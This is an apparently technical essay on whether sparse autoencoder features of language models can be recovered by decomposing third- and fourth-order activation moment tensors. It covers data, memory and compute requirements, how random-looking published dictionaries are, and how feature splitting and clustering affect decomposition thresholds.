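
The required number of tokens grows as 1/p² because the feature's total contribution grows in proportion to Np, the number of tokens it appears on, while the accumulated noise from every other token grows as √N. Seeing the feature a fixed number of times takes only a number of tokens proportional to 1/p. With s = 100 and d = 8,192, the rule gives about 3/p² tokens.

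| Frequency of the feature | Tokens to see it 1,000 times | Tokens for it to stand out in fourth moments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1 in 1 million | 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹² |
| 1 in 12 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁸ |

The frequency in the third row is close to the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a latent in the largest Sonnet dictionary. With the 40 billion tokens used to train the GPT-4 autoencoder, fourth moments would reveal only features more common than about 1 in 116,000, which is a hundred times the frequency in the third row.

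*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the company Goodfire, describes recording activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, at 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU machine. Ten machines recorded 3 billion tokens in six hours. At that speed, the ten machines would take 28 days to process 3.4 × 10¹¹ tokens. A single machine would take a little over two years to record 1,000 occurrences of a feature that appears once in a billion tokens, and about 7 million years to record enough for that feature to stand out in the fourth moments.

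If the frequencies of a dictionary's 33.6 million features follow Zipf's law and 100 features are active per token on average, the rarest has a frequency of about 1 in 6 million. Making it stand out would take 10¹⁴ tokens, about 300 times as many as if all features were equally common. With 40 billion tokens, only the 650,000 most common features, about 2 percent, would stand out.

Rare features greatly increase the number of tokens needed, even for a small dictionary. At Llama Scope's width and number of active latents, a feature that appears once in a million tokens requires about 7.5 × 10¹¹ tokens, whereas 6.6 million would be enough if all features were equally common.

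A rare feature is easier to find if it is strong. Its weight in the fourth cumulant grows as the fourth power of its value, so a feature twice as strong as the others has 16 times the weight and takes 1/256 as many tokens to find. The number of active features, s, matters almost as much, since the number of tokens needed, N, grows as s⁴ at a fixed frequency.

### Memory

A symmetric tensor has about d³/6 distinct entries at order three and d⁴/24 at order four. At 4 bytes each, they take up:

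| Width d | Order three | Order four |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 46 GB | 47 TB |
| 8,192 | 367 GB | 751 TB |
| 12,288 | 1.2 TB | 3.8 PB |

The third-order tensor fits in the memory of a single large server at the two smaller widths. The fourth-order tensor needs a storage system, but a feasible one. Storing only the distinct entries slows calculations because the entries needed together lie far apart in memory, as Sherman and Kolda (2019) note in *Estimating Higher-Order Moments Using Symmetric Tensor Decomposition*. Storing every entry multiplies the memory required by 6 at order three and 24 at order four, so the largest fourth-order tensor would take 91 PB.

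Implicit methods avoid storing the tensor. Many decomposition algorithms use it only to turn one vector into another. They take a current guess v for a direction, multiply the tensor by v along three of its four indices, and use the result as the next guess. For a fourth moment, that result is the average over tokens of

⟨y, v⟩³ y,

which an observer can compute from the activations directly. The correction for the cumulant, 3⟨v, Cv⟩Cv, needs only the covariance matrix C. Tokens on which v has a large inner product dominate the average, so the guess moves towards a direction that is sometimes strongly active.

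Sherman and Kolda apply the same idea to fitting all m directions at once. A pass over the data takes about N × m × d operations, whereas working from a stored tensor of order k takes about m × d^k. Running a sparse autoencoder's encoder over the same tokens also takes roughly N × m × d operations, because it too multiplies every activation by every direction.

The implicit method saves operations only if the number of tokens, N, is smaller than d^{k−1}. At a width of 8,192, that limit is 67 million tokens at order three and 5.5 × 10¹¹ at order four. Third moments of the Sonnet dictionary need at least 1.5 × 10¹¹ tokens, so each implicit pass would take over 2,000 times as many operations as a pass over the stored third-moment tensor. At order four, the two methods take a similar number of operations.

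The memory problem remains, because the observer has to keep the activations or produce them again for each pass. Goodfire's 3 billion activations took up 33 TB after compression. At the same rate, 3.4 × 10¹¹ activations would take up 3.7 PB, five times as much as the fourth-order tensor at a width of 8,192. Sherman and Kolda also discuss a version that uses random batches of data, which would let an observer discard each batch after use.

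In a small experiment, Anandkumar and colleagues recovered directions this way without forming the tensor. They used 1,000 samples in 100 dimensions with up to 500 directions, and random starting points worked much better than the theory predicts. But each sample contained only one direction and a little noise, which makes recovery far easier than when each sample is a sum of 100 features. Implicit methods also don't reduce the sampling error, because they work with the same empirical tensor.

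### Running time

Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial in the input size, but whether it is practical to run depends on the exponent. The table shows published running times and the operations they imply at a width of 8,192, omitting constants, logarithms and factors for badly conditioned inputs. The third-order rows use the largest m that each method can handle, and the fourth-order rows use m = 33.6 million.

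| Method | Order | Running time | Largest m | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral, Hopkins and colleagues (2016) | 3 | m d⁴ with ordinary matrix multiplication | d^{4/3} (165,000) | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Spectral, Ding and colleagues | 3 | d^{6.05} | d^{3/2} (741,000) | 5 × 10²³ |
| The same, ordinary matrix multiplication | 3 | d^{7.5} | d^{3/2} (741,000) | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Sum-of-squares, Ma and colleagues | 3 | (m d)^{12} or more | d^{3/2} (741,000) | over 10¹¹⁷ |
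| Spectral, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) | 4 | m² d³ | d² | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| FOOBI | 4 | m³ d⁴ | d² | 2 × 10³⁸ |
| Sum-of-squares, Ma and colleagues | 4 | m d²⁴ or more | d² | over 10¹⁰¹ |

For scale, at 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of a recent GPU, the 480 GPU-hours of Goodfire's run would amount to 1.7 × 10²¹ operations. A cluster of 100,000 such GPUs would do 3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. Passing 40 billion tokens once through the encoder of the GPT-4 autoencoder takes about 10²² operations if GPT-4's width is 8,192, and training takes a few times more.

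The sum-of-squares algorithms are impractical on any computer, but they matter because they show which ranks are reachable in polynomial time. The spectral methods were designed to reach the same ranks faster.

The exponent of 6.05 in the abstract of Ding and colleagues is correct, and their main theorem gives a slightly better 6.043. On the imaginary cluster, d^{6.05} operations would take under two hours. But the exponent relies on theoretical methods for multiplying rectangular matrices that nobody uses in practice, because they are faster only for enormous matrices. With ordinary multiplication the exponent is 7.5, and the same calculation would take about 70 years. Memory is another obstacle, because one step finds m eigenvectors with d³ entries each, and at m = d^{3/2} these would occupy 1.6 exabytes at 4 bytes per entry.

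The 2016 method of Hopkins and colleagues is feasible with about half of Goodfire's budget, but it handles at most about d^{4/3} directions, fewer than the smallest Sonnet dictionary contains.

At order four, the 2022 algorithm of Hopkins and colleagues looks surprisingly feasible. The 6 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest Sonnet dictionary would take the cluster about ten weeks, and building the tensor from 3.4 × 10¹¹ tokens would take another two. This is still thousands of times the computation needed to train an autoencoder. For Llama Scope's larger dictionary, the decomposition takes about 10²¹ operations, less than Goodfire's run could supply. If Llama 3.1 8B had only as many features as that dictionary has latents, and they were equally common and independent, a well-funded group could probably attempt the decomposition today. For real models, the 1/p² factor for rare features is a bigger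 obstacle than the running time.

### How autoencoder training scales

Gao and colleagues measured how many tokens an autoencoder needs before its reconstruction error stops improving. For a dictionary of size m, the number grew as about m^{0.65} for GPT-4 and m^{0.6} for GPT-2 small. Doubling the dictionary therefore raises the tokens needed for GPT-4 by a factor of about 1.6. If features are equally common and a fixed number are active per token, doubling the dictionary doubles the tokens needed to see every feature a given number of times and quadruples the tokens needed to estimate the moments.

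Gao and colleagues point out that the 0.65 power must eventually stop holding. A latent learns only from the tokens on which it fires, and the average latent fires on N × s/m of them. If N grows more slowly than m, this number shrinks towards zero, leaving the average latent with almost no examples from which to learn a direction. They note that the exponent could in theory stay very slightly below 1, because with their initialization an infinitely wide autoencoder would reconstruct perfectly before any training, but this should not matter at realistic sizes.

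For the average latent, the breakdown is far off. The GPT-4 run used about 2,400 tokens per latent. With 100 latents active per token, each latent would get about 240,000 training examples on average. If the trend continued, each latent in a dictionary 1,000 times larger would still get about 21,000. Rare latents would run short of examples much sooner. A feature that appears once in a billion tokens occurs only about 40 times in the whole GPT-4 run.

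The measured exponent also does not predict how many tokens it takes to learn every feature. Gao and colleagues defined convergence by reconstruction error, to which a very rare feature contributes almost nothing, so an autoencoder can converge by that measure while many of its rarest latents are still poorly trained.

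## Testing whether learned features look like random directions

The d^{3/2} thresholds come from theorems about directions drawn independently at random. We can compare a published dictionary's decoder directions with random vectors, although we cannot observe the language model's feature directions.

### What a random dictionary would look like

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity of two directions, which equals their inner product when both are unit vectors. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For random directions, it follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.011 when the width d is 8,192.

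A large dictionary has so many pairs that some fall far out in the tails. The chance that a random pair has a similarity above t is roughly e^{−dt²/2}. Setting the expected number of such pairs to one gives a typical value for the largest similarity:

- √(2 ln m / d) between one latent and its nearest neighbour among the m others;
- √(4 ln m / d) for the closest of all m²/2 pairs.

For 33.6 million directions at a width of 8,192, the two formulas give 0.065 and 0.09. Both formulas give slightly high values. He et al. drew random directions at a width of 4,096 and found a largest similarity of 0.09 among 32,768 of them and 0.10 among 131,072, where the second formula gives 0.10 and 0.11.

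Another test compares the eigenvalues of the matrix Σ a_i a_iᵀ with those of a random dictionary. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared similarities between its eigenvector and every latent. The eigenvalues add up to m, so their average is m/d. In a random dictionary they all lie between about (m/d)(1 − √(d/m))² and (m/d)(1 + √(d/m))². For the largest Sonnet dictionary at a width of 8,192, this range is within about 3 percent of the average, 4,096. The range is wider relative to the average for smaller dictionaries. With 16,384 directions at Gemma 2 2B's width of about 2,300, the eigenvalues run from 0.4 to 1.9 times the average.

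A dictionary can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Eleven nearly parallel latents would fail the similarity test, but they would add at most 11 to an eigenvalue of 4,096. If instead every latent in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary had a similarity of 0.06 with one common direction, three times the random value, the eigenvalue along that direction would be nine times the average. But this would raise the similarity of any two latents by only about 0.004, which is too small to detect against a standard deviation of 0.021.

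### Nearest neighbours and feature splitting

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) gives the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour for eight language models. Each autoencoder has 64 latents per dimension and was trained on all layers of its model at once. The table compares five of these averages with the formula for random directions. Pythia is a family of small open models made for research.

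| Language model | Width d | Latents m | Nearest neighbour, random | Nearest neighbour, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 32,768 | 0.20 | 0.275 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 49,152 | 0.17 | 0.258 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2,048 | 131,072 | 0.11 | 0.180 |
| Gemma 2 2B | about 2,300 | about 147,000 | 0.10 | 0.249 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 196,608 | 0.09 | 0.215 |

All five measured similarities are well above the random value. Within the Pythia family, the measured similarity falls as models get wider, but the random value falls faster, so the wider model is further from random. The Gemma average is about 12 standard deviations from zero.

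Nearest neighbours are a tiny fraction of all pairs, though. Across all pairs of latents in the Pythia dictionaries, the same paper found that the distribution of similarities was only slightly heavier-tailed and more positive than the random one. Training on all layers could have filled the dictionary with copies of the same latent, one for each layer. To check for this, the researchers made an artificial dictionary of noisy copies, and its distribution had a second peak near 0.5. The real dictionaries had very few pairs that similar.

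Results are similar for autoencoders trained on a single layer. Near-duplicates are rare in Gemma Scope, but Michaud and colleagues found that nearest neighbours at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B were still much closer than they would be among random directions.

In Llama Scope, He and colleagues started from a latent for historical events that harmed humanity and collected 36 similar latents, which responded to things like wars, pandemics and hurricanes. The least similar pair had a similarity of 0.28, which is 18 times the standard deviation for random directions. This figure doesn't describe a typical neighbourhood, because the researchers chose these latents for being close together. They also took them from three different autoencoders, so some pairs may be one feature found twice. But a random dictionary of this size would probably not contain even one pair this similar.

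Templeton and colleagues published no similarity values for Sonnet, but they listed neighbouring latents. The latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco, are close to the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. In a random dictionary, a latent's neighbours would be unrelated to its meaning.

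Feature splitting adds to these clusters as dictionaries grow, as when Sonnet's single San Francisco latent became eleven. But some added latents carry new information. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents. Many latents in the larger dictionary had a close counterpart in the smaller one, but 657 did not. The smaller autoencoder reconstructed activations considerably worse on inputs where those 657 were active, so they carried information that it lacked. Even these new latents can be closer to the old ones than chance would predict. In one example, the nearest old latents had a similarity of about 0.3 to the new one, compared with 0.13 by chance.

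### Larger-scale structure

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether latents that are active together also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of 16,384 latents at layer 12 fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They then sorted the latents into a few groups, called lobes, using only these records and not the directions. One lobe covered mainly code and mathematics.

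They then trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction. It beat the same classifier trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations. The lobes also matched clusters based on direction better than shuffled labels did, by 954 standard deviations. These figures measure how certain the link between lobe and direction is, not how strong it is. The random model assumes that features' directions are unrelated to which features occur together. These results contradict that assumption, which similarities alone can't test.

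Li and colleagues also measured the eigenvalues of the directions' covariance, which is Σ a_i a_iᵀ with the mean direction removed and the result rescaled. The 100 largest eigenvalues fell roughly as a power of their position in descending order, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12 and about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24. By that fit, the first eigenvalue is about nine times the hundredth at layer 12 and about three times at the other two layers. The ratio would be about 1.1 for 16,384 random directions.

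If the layer-12 power law held for all of the roughly 2,300 eigenvalues, the average squared similarity of two latents would be about 1.8 times the random value of 1/d, so a typical similarity would be 0.028 instead of 0.021. This is consistent with the finding that the distribution over all pairs looks nearly random, but the calculation extrapolates far beyond the 100 eigenvalues used to fit the power law.

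Finer structure was harder to find. Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms, in which the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". They first searched the latents and found mostly noise. In the model's own activations, they found clear parallelograms only after removing dimensions for irrelevant properties such as word length.

According to Li and colleagues, Park, Choe and others found that language models represent hierarchically related concepts as orthogonal and categorical concepts as polytopes, shapes with one corner per member. If the four seasons formed a regular polytope centred on zero, each pair would have a similarity of −1/3, far outside the random range. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that n + 1 features in n dimensions must take this regular form if their matrix Σ a_i a_iᵀ is a multiple of the identity. The three vectors at 120 degrees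 are the case n = 2. The eigenvalues of such a group are all equal, so only the similarities show that it isn't random.

### Opposite pairs of frequently active latents

The largest departures from randomness involve dense latents, which are active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that many of them come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. They compared each latent with every other latent, multiplied the encoder similarity by the decoder similarity, and took the largest product as its score. Most latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9, which requires both similarities to exceed 0.9 in magnitude. Nearly identical pairs would also score highly, but the researchers found none. In a random dictionary of 16,384 directions at this width, the most negative similarity would be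 about −0.13.

Gao and colleagues noticed such pairs in GPT-2 small in 2024. They guessed that training had failed and that the less active latent was cancelling errors introduced by the other.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the language model or from the autoencoder's training. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B from the activations, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new dictionary had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense directions seem to come from the model. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others affect the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions, but Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of them.

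The doubling, by contrast, comes from the autoencoder. A ReLU latent can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that is often positive and often negative. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) solves the single-variable case exactly. The best autoencoder uses one latent if the variable is zero more than half the time and two opposite latents if it is dense. The paper also reports that the pairs disappear when the activation function allows negative values.

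In a moment tensor, two opposite latents lie on one line and count as one component. Counting them this way hardly changes m, because the layer-25 dictionary has only about 100 dense latents. But each dense latent is active on more than 10 percent of tokens, so together they account for at least ten of the active latents on an average token.

### How a sparsity penalty can split one feature

Some clusters may come from a single feature that needs several dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) analysed how a standard autoencoder handles a feature whose values lie at distance t from the origin in an n-dimensional subspace.

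One of their theorems counts the latents that accurate reconstruction requires. Suppose that at most k latents can be active for the feature at a time, with k less than n, and that the error must stay below ε. The dictionary then needs at least a constant times

(t/ε)^{(n−k)/k}

directions, provided that the feature's values fill at least a small patch of the sphere. For a circle with one active latent and an error of 10 percent, each direction covers 5.7 degrees on either side of its line, so covering the circle takes 16 latents. With one active latent and eight dimensions, the number grows as the seventh power of t/ε. If k is at least n, however, n perpendicular latents are enough.

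Another theorem shows that adding latents can lower the usual L1 penalty, which is λ per unit of activation, even when n perpendicular latents already span the subspace. For example, suppose a point at distance t from the origin lies halfway between the directions of two perpendicular latents. Reconstructing it exactly with those two takes an activation of t/√2 from each, for a total penalty of about 1.41λt. A third latent pointing directly at the point would reconstruct it with a penalty of λt.

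The general proof looks at the error that the perpendicular latents leave behind. With a loss of half the squared error plus the penalty, the best activations fall short of the true coordinates by λ. When all n latents are active, the remaining error is therefore λ in every coordinate, with varying signs. Now add a latent in a unit direction with coordinates c_1, …, c_n. On inputs whose signs match, its inner product with the error is

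λ(|c_1| + … + |c_n|).

The sum in brackets is greater than 1 unless the new direction lies along one of the old ones. The first small amount of activation therefore reduces the error term by more than it increases the penalty, and the loss falls. Dalili and Mahdavi also proved that turning a duplicate latent slightly away from the original can always lower the loss. Minimising the loss can therefore spread surplus latents out within the subspace, and when there are many of them, neighbouring latents are nearly parallel.

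This doesn't prove that training must split features, since an extra latent could be more useful for a different feature. The theorem also assumes the best possible activations for each input, which a one-layer encoder may be unable to compute. That may be why Michaud and colleagues' toy autoencoders stopped at about two latents per dimension when points varied in intensity. An encoder latent can use a threshold to pick out a narrow arc when all points are equally strong, but when their strength varies, a threshold low enough for weak points also lets in strong points from a much wider arc. The L1 theorem also doesn't cover TopK autoencoders, including those of Llama Scope and GPT-4, which keep only a fixed number of the most active latents.

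Dalili and Mahdavi's measurements on published dictionaries show moderate splitting. They clustered the latents of a GPT-2 dictionary and of a 65,536-latent dictionary for Mistral-7B, an open model with a width of 4,096. For each cluster of more than three latents, they counted the dimensions needed to explain 80 percent of its variance. The median ratio of latents to dimensions was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B. Even perpendicular latents would have a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5, because the measure ignores a fifth of the variance and subtracts the cluster's mean. The typical cluster is therefore redundant, but far less so than the covering theorem allows.

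The months of the year are a clearer case. They form a ring in calendar order at layer 8 of Mistral-7B, and moving an activation around the ring changes the model's calendar predictions. The published dictionary has at least 77 latents that respond to month names, and the 12 most important account for only 28 percent of those latents' total activation.

In an experiment with artificial data, splitting became severe when too few latents were active. Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK autoencoders on sums of four features, each with between 1 and 16 dimensions. With 64 active latents, a 16-dimensional feature used about 32 latents, or two per dimension. With 32 active latents, it used about 647, and the explained variance within its subspace fell from 93 to 47 percent. Four-dimensional features used about eight latents in both cases. The covering theorem predicts this because 32 active latents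 shared among four features average eight per feature, fewer than the 16 dimensions of the largest features.

As a remedy, they propose an autoencoder whose units are small groups of directions and whose sparsity limit applies to the number of active groups. They tested it against standard autoencoders in a matched comparison on GPT-2, using ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and colours. For each family, they selected units that detected it and used them to predict which member was present. The predictions were correct 86 percent of the time with the grouped design and 69 percent with the best standard autoencoder, though the grouped design's reconstruction was slightly worse. The improvement suggests that the latents in some clusters are pieces of a single feature.

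### Geometry from the model and geometry from the autoencoder

If two autoencoders trained on the same model learn different directions, at least one of those directions probably does not come from the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia-160M from different random starting points and matched their latents. On average, the matched latents were less similar when the dictionary was larger or more latents were active, and more similar after longer training. If similarity keeps falling as dictionaries grow to millions of latents, a good part of their geometry is specific to one training run.

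Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement because the runs share an architecture and a loss. For example, every run with ReLU latents would produce pairs of opposite directions, even though the doubling isn't in the model. He et al. ran a somewhat stronger test by comparing TopK autoencoders with ones that use an L1 penalty. The closest matches were far more similar than those between two random dictionaries, so these directions don't depend on one way of enforcing sparsity. Both designs still assume that each latent has a single direction.

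Li and colleagues replaced the decoder with random directions and showed that the lobes reflect something the autoencoder learned, but not that the language model had learned it. An untrained language model would be a more demanding control. Topics and repeated words in text give even an untrained network's activations some structure, which an autoencoder could turn into clusters. Geometry that also appears with an untrained model can't be evidence of what the language model learned.

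A random-looking dictionary also doesn't show that a model's features are random. The near-random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues found to score well would pass both tests in this section, whatever the model's features looked like.

Even a well-trained autoencoder can distort similarities between latents through feature absorption, in which the main latents for a property do not activate and a more specific latent represents it instead. Dalili and Mahdavi measured this with the first letters of words. In GPT-2 dictionaries with 120 active latents, all the main latents for a letter were inactive while another latent represented it in 21 to 35 percent of cases, depending on the type of standard autoencoder. Suppose the model represents a letter and a word with perpendicular vectors of equal length. A latent for the word that has absorbed the letter points along their sum, so its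 cosine similarity to the letter's own latent is 0.71 instead of zero.

A related problem is that dense latents are active together so often that different combinations of them reconstruct the activations equally well. Sun and colleagues caution that the latents may span the right subspace without matching the model's own directions.

### Which random-model conditions fail

The table gives the size of each failure in Gemma 2 2B and its most likely source.

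| Condition | Random value | Measured value | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours are almost perpendicular | similarity of 0.10 | 0.249 on average | Related features in the model, plus splitting and absorption by the autoencoder |
| No two directions are nearly opposite | −0.13 at the extreme | beyond −0.9 for most latents active on over 30% of tokens | Dense directions in the model, doubled by the autoencoder |
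| Large eigenvalues are nearly equal | first is 1.1 times the hundredth | about 9 times at layer 12, about 3 times at layers 0 and 24 | Unclear |
| Directions are unrelated to which features occur together | no better than chance | 74 standard deviations above chance | Unclear without an untrained control |

Li and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the activations fall off much more slowly than those of the dictionary, so the dictionary's uneven spectrum is not simply a copy of the data's. Its source is hard to identify. It could come from the model's rare features, which contribute little to the variance of the activations but count as much as any other in the dictionary, or from the way the autoencoder divides its latents among the model's features.

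## What non-random directions and co-occurring features do to the barrier

Wein's evidence for a barrier at d^{3/2} assumes random feature directions. Learned directions fail several tests of randomness, so the theorem doesn't cover a language model's features. Much of the evidence suggests that these features are harder to recover than random ones.

### What a bound for random inputs covers

Wein's theorem averages over random draws of the components, so it shows only that low-degree polynomials fail on typical random inputs when the number of components is above d^{3/2}. It doesn't apply to one particular dictionary, or to dictionaries drawn from another distribution. If a model's features happened to be conveniently arranged, a fast method could recover far more than d^{3/2} of them without contradicting the theorem.

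The algorithms lose their guarantees for the same reason. Ma and colleagues proved their third-order result only for directions drawn at random from the sphere. Outside this random model, there is neither a proof that fast methods work below d^{3/2} nor evidence that they fail above it.

The bound does extend to general-purpose algorithms. Smoothed analysis adds random perturbations to arbitrary starting vectors. If the starting vectors are all zero, only the perturbations remain, so a noise-tolerant algorithm with a smoothed guarantee must also work on random Gaussian vectors, for which Wein expects the same threshold. To get past d^{3/2}, an algorithm would have to use some property that distinguishes a model's features from random vectors.

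### Features in separate blocks

Suppose the residual stream divides into B perpendicular subspaces of equal dimension, that every feature lies in one of them, and that the observer knows the subspaces. Within each block the directions are random. Every tensor entry that mixes blocks is zero, so the observer can decompose B small tensors separately. Each block has a threshold of (d/B)^{3/2}, and the total is

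B × (d/B)^{3/2} = d^{3/2}/√B.

The table gives the result at a width of 4,096.

| Blocks | Dimension of each | Threshold of each | Total, third moments | Total, fourth moments (d²/B) | Memory for third moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 262,144 | 262,144 | 16.8 million | 46 GB |
| 4 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 131,072 | 4.2 million | 2.9 GB |
| 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 1.05 million | 0.18 GB |
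| 64 | 64 | 512 | 32,768 | 262,144 | 0.01 GB |

Dividing the space into blocks lowers the total threshold because features that share a block overlap more. With 16 equal blocks, a typical inner product within a block is four times as large as in the full space. The total is also less than d^{3/2} when the blocks are unequal. Llama Scope's larger dictionary has half of d^{3/2} latents, which would be twice the total threshold of d^{3/2}/4 if the features fell into 16 equal blocks.

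The blocks reduce the amount of computation. With ordinary matrix multiplication, the spectral method of Ding and colleagues takes about d^{7.5} operations, or 10^27 at this width. Running it on sixteen blocks takes about 2 × 10^19 operations in total, or five hours on one GPU at 10^15 operations per second.

Even unlimited computing inside small blocks would not recover more than d^{3/2} directions either. Third moments determine at most (b + 1)(b + 2)/6 generic directions in a block of dimension b, or about db/6 across all d/b blocks. That total exceeds d^{3/2} only if b is above about 6√d, which is roughly 380 at a width of 4,096, and blocks of that size are too large for brute force.

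Dividing features by topic does raise the threshold. Suppose the text divides into G topics, each feature is active in only one topic, and the observer knows the topic of every token. The observer can then compute a separate moment tensor for each topic, containing only that topic's features. Each tensor has the full width d, so the threshold is d^{3/2} per topic and G × d^{3/2} in total. At a width of 4,096, 128 topics would bring the total to 33.6 million, the size of the largest Sonnet dictionary. At 8,192, 46 topics would be enough.

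Topics also reduce the data required. Each of the G topics has 1/G of the tokens, but its features are G times as frequent there. The number of tokens needed grows as 1/p², where p is a feature's frequency, so the total falls by a factor of G.

This doesn't contradict Wein's result, which applies to an observer who sees one set of moments for all the components together. The labels provide extra information. Real features would fit the scheme only partly, because features for grammar or sentence position are active in every topic and would count towards every threshold.

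### Nearly parallel directions

Take two features with equal weights whose directions are unit vectors with cosine similarity c. Fourth-order methods work with the matrix

(a_1⊗a_1)(a_1⊗a_1)ᵀ + (a_2⊗a_2)(a_2⊗a_2)ᵀ.

The two products have inner product c², so the matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues, 1 + c² and 1 − c². As c approaches 1, the first approaches 2, which is what a single feature of double weight would produce. The nonzero second eigenvalue distinguishes two features from one. When c is 0.99, this eigenvalue is only about 0.02, and a larger sampling error hides it.

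Sampling error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tokens, so the number of tokens needed to detect the second eigenvalue grows as 1/(1 − c²)².

| Cosine similarity | Smaller eigenvalue | Tokens needed, relative to perpendicular features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 28 times |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 2,500 times |

The average similarity between nearest neighbours in the Gemma 2 2B dictionary, 0.249, would therefore cause little difficulty. The problem arises only for much closer pairs, which feature splitting might produce.

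The smoothed fourth-order theorem of Ma and colleagues describes the same effect for a whole dictionary. It bounds the relative error in the recovered directions by a constant times

(error in the tensor / smallest eigenvalue) × κ,

where the smallest eigenvalue is that of the matrix above, extended to all m features. The condition number κ measures how much the remaining steps magnify errors. It depends on the products a_i⊗a_i and on the vectors a_i⊗(a_i⊗a_j − a_j⊗a_i)⊗a_j for every pair of features. For a perpendicular pair, the second kind of vector has length 1.41, but at a similarity of 0.99 it has length 0.2. Nearly parallel features therefore weaken the guarantee through both factors.

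Four or more features in one plane are worse. Each feature's outer product with itself can then be written as a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix, and these matrices form a three-dimensional space, so the products are linearly dependent. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore exactly zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee. A ring of twelve month features would have this effect if it lay exactly in a plane.

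Smoothing keeps the condition number below some power of d, which can still be enormous. In *Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions*, Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues (2013) proved that fifth-order tensors with up to d²/2 smoothed components can be decomposed if the error in each entry is at most (ρ/d)^{243}, where ρ is the typical length of the random movement. Even if ρ is 1, as long as the vectors themselves, this limit is about 10^−878 at a width of 4,096. The algorithm may tolerate much more error in practice, but the proof gives no useful assurance for moments estimated from text.

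### Why random directions are the easier case

For generic directions, the best fast algorithms for third-order tensors handle far fewer than d^{3/2} components. In *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*, Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024) gave an algorithm that handles up to (2 − ε)d components for any fixed ε above zero, improving on the previous record of 4d/3. At a width of 4,096, the new limit is just under 8,192 components, about 1/32 of d^{3/2}.

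Their method uses a flattening, which turns the tensor into a matrix whose rank should reveal the number of components. In the plain d × d² flattening, each component adds one to the rank, so the count stops at d. Kothari and colleagues use larger matrices, controlled by a whole number p. For each p, the matrix has room for at most

(2p + 1)/(p + 1) × d

components. This is 1.5d for p = 1 and 1.9d for p = 9, but it never reaches 2d. The matrix also grows quickly with p. At p = 9 and a width of 4,096, it has about 378 million rows.

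Kothari and colleagues also proved that, for a d × d × d tensor, no flattening of the same type can keep adding a fixed amount of rank per component beyond 2d components. If the matrix entries may be polynomials of degree D in the tensor's entries, the limit is still a constant times d, with the constant depending on D.

Ding and colleagues build a matrix from two copies of the third-moment tensor, which makes it a flattening of degree two. It can work for up to d^{3/2} random directions because its unwanted terms are small compared with the signal, so its rank doesn't have to equal the number of components exactly. But these terms are small only when the directions are nearly perpendicular.

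Other algorithms for random directions rely on the sum of cubes Σ ⟨a_i, x⟩³ having its highest peaks near the true directions. This can fail if the directions all lean slightly toward a common direction. Suppose all 16,384 directions in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary had a similarity of 0.06 with one common direction. The sum there would be 16,384 × 0.06³, or about 3.5, while the peak at a single feature is about 1. The highest peak would not be near any feature. An observer could remove one such direction from the data, but many overlapping clusters would be harder to correct for.

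None of this proves that generic tensors of rank above 2d are hard to decompose. The limits rule out only flattenings whose rank grows steadily with the number of components, not other methods. They also apply to tensors built from three separate sets of vectors, whereas a moment tensor uses the same set three times. UC Davis' article on the work still describes 2d as a suspected breaking point for all fast algorithms.

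At order four, this gap disappears, because the guarantees for generic directions also reach a constant times d².

### NP-hardness and conditions that a user can check

Tensor decomposition is NP-hard in the worst case, but as Wein points out, worst-case hardness does not imply that average inputs are hard. A language model's features are unlikely to be a worst case. Still, because of NP-hardness, a guarantee must assume something about the directions. A condthat users can check is more useful than an assumption of randomness.

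Kruskal's theorem has such an explicit condition. The Kruskal rank k of a set of directions is the largest number such that every k of them are linearly independent. For the third moments of m features, the decomposition is unique if

2m ≤ 3k − 2.

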